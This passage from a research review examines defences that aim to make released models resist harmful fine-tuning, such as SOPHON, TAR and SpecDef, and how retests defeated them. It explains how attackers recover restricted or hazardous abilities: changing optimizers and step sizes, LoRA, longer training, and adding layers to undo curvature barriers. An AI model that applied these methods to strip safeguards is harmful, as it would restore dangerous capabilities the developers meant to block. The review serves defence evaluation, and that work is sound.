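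A larger learning rate may therefore free Momentum too. At $10^{-2}$, the SOPHON model averaged 39.2% after 20 epochs, with a standard deviation of 34.8 points. Deng and colleagues dismiss this rate as too high for fine-tuning, since the original model also did badly, averaging 41.9%. But an attacker keeps the best run, and averages conceal it. The highest of several accuracies is at least the mean of their squares divided by their mean. For five runs, that gives

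$$\frac{39.2^2 + 0.8 \times 34.8^2}{39.2} \approx 64,$$

where the factor 0.8 allows for the usual way of estimating a standard deviation from five values. At least one run must have reached about 64%, slightly above the 62.8% from scratch at the same rate, and it did so within the standard 20 epochs.

Deng and colleagues describe the accuracy in the extended runs as "slightly better" than from scratch and stress that it took about ten times the effort, 40 to 50 epochs against 3 or 4. But training from scratch gets close to its limit of around 65% in a few epochs, and more epochs would not take it to 78.8%. An attacker who wants the better model needs the longer run, which is still modest. Fifty epochs come to 12,500 steps, about a tenth of the 120,000 that the defender simulates with SOPHON's default settings.

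According to the abstract, fine-tuning a protected model incurs an "overhead comparable to or even greater than training from scratch". This is true of the time needed to reach a given moderate accuracy, but it doesn't cover the final accuracy an attacker can reach. The Adadelta and Adam runs meet the paper's definition of a partial success for the attacker.

The conference's programme committee raised the same point in the review published with the paper, where it counted any gain over training from scratch as a partial success. It was also concerned that the experiments covered only some ways of training and adapting a model, which left the results for others unclear. The extended runs support the first concern, and they needed only a standard optimizer and longer training.

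### NTLBench

Hong and colleagues at the University of Sydney included SOPHON in NTLBench, a benchmark published with their survey at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The benchmark compares SOPHON with the original non-transferable method from 2021 and three successors, CUTI-domain, H-NTL and CUPI-domain. They ran the attacks on VGG-13, a small network, with CIFAR and STL as the two domains. The attacker had 10% of the training data and up to 50 epochs. The following accuracies are from before and after an attack that fine-tuned the whole network on the restricted domain.

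| Method | Original domain, before | Restricted domain, before | Original domain, after | Restricted domain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method (2021) | 83.9% | 9.9% | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| H-NTL | 87.2% | 9.9% | 84.7% | 53.3% |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0% | 11.3% | 51.9% | 58.4% |
| SOPHON | 69.5% | 24.8% | 68.0% | 72.9% |

SOPHON, the only one of the five designed to withstand this attack, ended with the highest accuracy on the restricted domain. Its accuracy exceeded the 65.7% that an ordinary model trained on the original domain scored there without fine-tuning, so the attack did more than undo the protection. Replacing the last layer and then training the whole network gave a similar result, 68.5%. Attacks that updated only the last layer failed, leaving SOPHON at 24.5% with the existing layer and 16.8% with a new one.

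There are good reasons not to treat this as a straightforward refutation of the 2024 results. Before the attack, the SOPHON model scored almost 19 points below the 88.2% that ordinary training gave on the original domain, and it still got a quarter of the restricted images right. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the original data raised its original-domain accuracy to 83.4%, which suggests that the protected model was badly tuned or had not trained for long enough. Hong and colleagues tried five values around the original for each setting and kept the one that best combined high original accuracy with low restricted accuracy on validation data. That procedure selects for performance at release, whereas SOPHON is meant to resist fine-tuning afterwards.

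The task was also harder in one respect than in Deng and colleagues' tests, where the original and restricted classes differed. CIFAR and STL share their labels in this benchmark, so the model had to keep recognising a cat in one collection while failing to recognise it in the other. Hong and colleagues' version of SOPHON did much better on a set of digit collections, scoring 95.2% on the original domain and 9.9% on the restricted one, but they report attacks only for CIFAR and STL. An attack on the digit models would have been a better test of non-fine-tunability.

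The two groups also got different results for the 2021 method. Fine-tuning restored accuracy on the restricted task to 84.4% in Deng and colleagues' experiment but to only 17.6% in NTLBench, where the attack also ruined the model's performance on its original task. Such results evidently depend heavily on the network and the training settings. NTLBench also gives no figure for a network trained from scratch on the attacker's data, so we can't tell from it whether SOPHON met its own standard, although 72.9% from such a small sample makes that doubtful. At the least, SOPHON's settings did not carry over to a new network and dataset with a modest search, and a defender who downloads the code could easily end up with a model as weakly protected as this one.

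Hong and colleagues also tried attacks that need no labelled restricted data. One of them, TransNTL, fine-tunes the model on slightly altered pictures from the original domain, using its own answers to the unaltered ones as targets. This raised SOPHON's accuracy on the restricted domain to 60.1%. Another, SHOT, adapts the model with unlabelled restricted images and reached 56.7%. Both attacks rely on the two domains sharing labels, so the model already knows the classes and only has to apply them to a new kind of picture. They would not work in the same way on a model trained on ImageNette and blocked from CIFAR-10, but they matter to a defender who wants to restrict which kinds of pictures a model works on rather than which classes it can recognize.

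### Gaps in the tests

The restricted tasks in Deng and colleagues' experiments were harmless, though generating faces somewhat resembles making fake portraits. None involved sensitive traits, violence or sexual content. The largest classifier had 53.9 million parameters, and the researchers left language, audio and other kinds of data to future work. In *Patronus*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), a team that also includes Deng, apply the approach to text-to-image models and unsafe pictures. They say earlier research of this type focused on "simple classification tasks" and does not readily transfer to such models. They report that their method withstands 500 steps of malicious fine-tuning, and they promise resistance "within a given budget", a more modest goal than making an attack take as much effort as training from scratch.

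Deng and colleagues assume an attacker who may try anything, but they tested only standard fine-tuning methods. They reset only the final layer of a network before fine-tuning, though they mention that people sometimes reset the last few. They say SOPHON was still effective against LoRA in preliminary experiments with CAFormer, but they give no figures.

The most serious omission is that Deng and colleagues did not test whether the protected model could still be fine-tuned for a permitted task, which is largely why people download pretrained models. They checked only that it could still do its original task as released. A model that resists fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 might still adapt well to medical scans or satellite photographs, or it might have become hard to fine-tune for anything. The ImageNette scores and attack results don't show which is true. If the model has become hard to fine-tune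 for anything, the defender would have lost most of the reason for releasing the parameters.

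## The same idea in open-weight language models, 2024 to 2026

The problem SOPHON addresses is harder in language models, because they are much larger than the image models Deng and colleagues tested, and because the defender usually wants to restrict a body of knowledge, or compliance with harmful requests, inside a system that performs thousands of other tasks. In August 2024, four months after SOPHON, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues published a method for this purpose, called TAR (tampering attack resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The paper cites SOPHON as concurrent work that extended MLAC, the 2022 algorithm for a tiny language model, to small image models.

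### How TAR works

TAR mainly tries to stop people from recovering hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry or hacking from a released model. The developer first installs an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to resist fine-tuning. Training pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text toward random vectors, and continued training on other text preserves the remaining abilities. The developer then repeats a cycle much like SOPHON's:

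1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text.
2. At intervals along the way, score the copy on hazardous text that it has not trained on.
3. Add up the gradients of these scores, using the same first-order approximation as SOPHON.
4. Combine the total with a gradient that protects permitted abilities, and update the real model.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

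where $L_{\text{TR}}$ scores the attacked copy and the two $\lambda$ terms are weights. SOPHON alternates between its two goals, whereas TAR combines them in each update. Its retention loss also has an extra term that keeps the activations on permitted text close to those of the model before this phase.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 cycles on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with about 150 times as many parameters as SOPHON's largest classifier. Their simulated attacks were only slightly longer than SOPHON's, at 64 steps instead of 50. The settings varied less, with one optimizer, one batch size and two learning rates, but the data varied more. One simulated attacker trained on permitted text before switching to hazardous text, because a similar attack had broken an earlier version of TAR. With this attack added to the training, such attacks recovered 29.7% accuracy, down from 58.7%. Simulating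 a known attack can therefore make a model more resistant to that kind of attack, but the defender has to discover the weakness before release.

For hazardous knowledge, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the negative of the entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, of the model's predictions for the next token. Entropy is highest when all $C$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. If $u$ is the uniform distribution, then

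$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \log C - H(p),$$

so raising the entropy pulls the predictions toward $u$. SOPHON's uniform loss is the same divergence with its arguments reversed, $\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$. Both are zero only when $p = u$, which gives the two methods the same target. Their gradients differ. On the logit of token $i$, TAR's is $p_i(\log p_i + H)$ and SOPHON's is $p_i - 1/C$. When a model is almost certain of one token, TAR's gradient on that token is near 0 and SOPHON's is near 1, so SOPHON's loss pushes harder against confident predictions.

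Tamirisa and colleagues also tried raising a capped cross-entropy, a simple alternative that Deng and colleagues had not tested. This hurt the simulated attacker only in the first few steps, and the attacker then quickly recovered. With the entropy loss, the attacker eventually failed at every step of the simulated run.

The next table shows results for biology. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The last column gives the average score across 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each, except in the first row, which repeats the unprotected model's score.

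| Method | General knowledge, at release | Hazardous biology, at release | Hazardous biology, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Maximum entropy, no simulated attacks | 65.0% | 33.2% | 65.8% |
| Inverse cross-entropy, no simulated attacks | 65.6% | 50.4% | 66.0% |
| MLAC, adapted | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| SOPHON, adapted | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

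The methods in the second and third rows use losses close to SOPHON's but no simulated fine-tuning, and the attacks restored most of the lost accuracy. This is direct evidence that the resistance comes from the simulated fine-tuning and not from the loss alone.

When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted SOPHON to language models, the resulting model resisted attack only because it had lost nearly all its abilities, including the permitted ones. Despite heavy tuning, they could not get a usable model. They adapted only the inverse cross-entropy loss, not the uniform loss, which is closer to the loss that worked for them. Their test shows that SOPHON does not transfer easily to language models, but a better adaptation may exist.

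TAR substantially reduced the model's general knowledge, by nearly 13 points in the biology test. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, a TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model for a permitted task, a test that Deng and colleagues omitted. Training on economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They warn that when the defence holds against an attack, the attacked model also does badly on general knowledge. A legitimate user whose data happened to include restricted material could therefore end up with a poor model.

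### Retesting TAR

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's public biology model. The group, from Princeton and Google, includes Henderson, who led the work on MLAC. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third recovered about 45% accuracy. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the unprotected model's accuracy.

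The original figures lay within the range of the new ones, but a software bug had made them too favourable. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that every data order in their tests had also occurred during the defence's training. In the first version of their paper, they claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the revised version, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps and report that results vary by 1,000 steps depending on the data order.

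Qi and colleagues also found that the defence produced extremely large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, and the first few updates probably damaged the model. An attacker who started with smaller steps avoided this and consistently recovered most of the accuracy. SOPHON's results suggest that it instead puts the model in a region where gradients are very weak. Both defences depend partly on the attacker using an unsuitable step size, which is easy to change.

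The hazardous knowledge was also still present. Fine-tuning on permitted text alone restored much of the accuracy on hazardous biology questions. TAR's first public model answered more than 45% of these questions correctly without any fine-tuning when the researchers used its normal chat format and read its full answers. A second version fixed that problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

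Averaging results across attacks had also made TAR look stronger. LoRA largely broke TAR in the original tests, but only two of the 28 attacks in the paper's first version used LoRA, so it barely affected the mean. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers specify the attacks a defence is meant to withstand, as manufacturers of safes do. One certificate for safes covers 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools.

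Differences between random seeds still complicate comparisons of defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a defence called BECON with RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful text toward noise. After 20 epochs of attack, RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 across three seeds, while BECON's stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise would have seemed clearly better if only the first seed had been tested, but its average was worse.

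*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps an attacker needed to reach 60% accuracy on hazardous biology. The TAR model took between 66 and 126 steps at four of the five learning rates. An undefended Llama model, which started from a higher score, took 10 to 30. At the lowest rate, the TAR model was still at 31% after 510 steps, but an attacker would use a higher rate. By this measure, TAR makes recovery a few times slower, but the attack is still short.

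### Look-ahead defences and longer attacks

Training against simulated attacks has become one of several standard approaches. In a survey of 15 defences for language models, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe a look-ahead class with the general form

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta).$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the released model safe and useful, and $R$ penalizes bad results after the simulated attack. MLAC and TAR belong to this class. The survey does not list SOPHON, but it fits the formula if $L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on the original domain and $R$ is the score of the fine-tuned copies. Other members use $R$ differently. CTRAP, for example, trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins its general abilities, which makes it useless to the attacker.

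In this class of defenses, the defender must choose the length of the simulated attack before release, and the attacker chooses the length of the real one afterwards. Raising the simulated attack from 8 steps to 64 made the resistance last longer in TAR's tests, but a defender cannot win this way because the attacker can always train for longer too.

Zloczower and colleagues tested this on six defences, four models and three learning rates, for 72 runs. Each attack lasted 3,375 steps. Every model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one with 0.528.

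All 72 became more harmful, but this counts increases as small as 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, though the defended model was much less capable than the undefended one from the start. The experiment did not include TAR, and its two look-ahead methods, Booster and CTRAP, each simulate only one step, so it is weaker evidence about defences that simulate 50 or 64. SOPHON's own extended runs provide some evidence about longer simulations, since fine-tuning with Adam and Adadelta eventually overcame its 50-step defence.

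*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, including a public TAR model. The researchers applied nine kinds of attack and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted only results that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10%, which excludes models that the attack had broken. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale. This shows that none of the five defences prevents a determined user from removing a model's refusals. The benchmark measures compliance with harmful requests, where TAR had claimed only a small benefit, and does not test TAR's protection of biology knowledge.

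### Why fine-tuning is hard to obstruct

Rosati and colleagues offer a theory of these failures. They treat resistance as an attempt to make fine-tuning take more training steps, and consider three ways to do so.

A defender could trap the model in a bad local minimum, a point where the harmful loss is high but any small change to the weights raises it further. Deng and colleagues describe SOPHON as leading the model to a "hard-to-escape local optimum". Rosati and colleagues consider this an unreliable barrier. Theoretical work on deep networks suggests that such minima are rare and may not always exist. Finding one is computationally intractable in general, and training with added noise can escape it. SOPHON's resistance looks more like a flat region than a true local minimum, since attackers using some other optimizers escaped it, though those using Momentum did not.

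The defender could instead move the parameters far from any good solution to the harmful task. This is difficult because pretraining brings the parameters close to good solutions for many tasks, and earlier attempts to increase the distance have worked poorly.

The remaining option is to increase curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. Suppose the loss in one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $x$ to $(1-\eta c)x$, which shrinks only if $\eta < 2/c$. If $c$ is 10,000, $x$ diverges when the step size exceeds 0.0002. Below that limit, each step in another direction with curvature 1 covers less than 0.02% of the remaining distance, so getting halfway takes at least about 3,500 steps.

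Rosati and colleagues built a defence, SpecDef, on this principle. A simple version replaces one weight $w$ with two weights in sequence, $a = \alpha w$ and $b = 1/\alpha$. Their product is still $w$, so the output does not change. But for a squared error with input $x$, the curvature with respect to $b$ is $a^2x^2$, which grows with the square of $\alpha$. SpecDef applies this to whole weight matrices. It multiplies their largest singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs, and adds a layer that cancels the change. With a multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning on hazardous biology broke the model within ten steps at all five learning rates tested. Before fine-tuning, the defence changed benchmark scores by a point or less, even with far larger multipliers.

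Rosati and colleagues then prove that an attacker can undo such a defence with modest extra work. The proof assumes a feed-forward network, bounded inputs, and activation functions that do not magnify differences and have bounded derivatives. They extend it to common architectures under further technical conditions. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can produce unlimited curvature. If the largest singular value in an $n$-layer network is $M$, an attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers and spreading the stretching among them. For example, three factors of 100 can replace one factor of a million. The attacker's extra work grows linearly with $k$, and therefore only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier.

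In an experiment on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing multipliers of $10^5$, $10^6$ and $10^7$ in all layers made the protected model about 4, 6 and 10 times larger, respectively. With the $10^7$ multiplier, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

The theorem covers only defences that slow training by raising the largest curvature, so it does not directly cover a flat region like the one SOPHON seems to create. Rosati and colleagues expect flat regions to be weaker defences still, because low curvature lets the attacker take larger steps safely. SOPHON's results at its highest learning rate fit that view, since at least one run did slightly better than training from scratch.

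Rosati and colleagues still see uses for these barriers. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally remove a model's refusals, and a barrier could make this less likely. It could also deter attackers with little skill or computing power, though not a state that wants help developing weapons. SpecDef is poorly suited to preventing accidents because it blocks all fine-tuning, including legitimate uses. The researchers suggest that future versions might restrict fine-tuning only on certain kinds of data.

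### Defending without a list of forbidden tasks

SOPHON and TAR both require the defender to choose the restricted task and collect examples of it. Wang, Li and colleagues, who had criticized that requirement, proposed Private Mask Pre-Training as an alternative in February 2026. It concentrates what the model learns in a subset of its parameters and keeps secret which ones they are. Anyone can download and run the whole model, but an outsider who fine-tunes it does not know which parameters matter. This hinders unauthorized fine-tuning for any task, although the measured effects are modest. It also gives up much of the benefit of open weights, since most users who adapt a model do not have its maker's permission to fine-tune it.

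*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, filters hazardous material out of the pretraining data, so the model never learns it but remains open to adaptation. The developer must still decide which topics to exclude, but does not have to predict how an attacker will fine-tune. Filtering also comes closer to SOPHON's ideal, in which an attacker gains nothing from the pretrained model on the restricted task. The attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, although the model's general language ability will still make that knowledge easier to teach.

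Rosati and colleagues included a filtered model in their biology test. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, it reached only 48% after 510 steps, while TAR passed 60% after 66 steps. At $3\times10^{-5}$, the filtered model took 126 steps to pass 60%, and TAR again took 66. Filtering outlasted every earlier defence in the test at these two rates. The comparison is imperfect because the filtered model had a different base model and started at 41%, compared with 29% for TAR. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer cannot apply it to a finished model.

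It is unclear how much resistance any of these methods provides in practice. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of open-weight risk management by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers test the same kinds of defences, the best withstand only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues argue that without a standard way to measure resistance, it is hard to judge which defences are promising or what precautions a developer should take before releasing a highly capable model.
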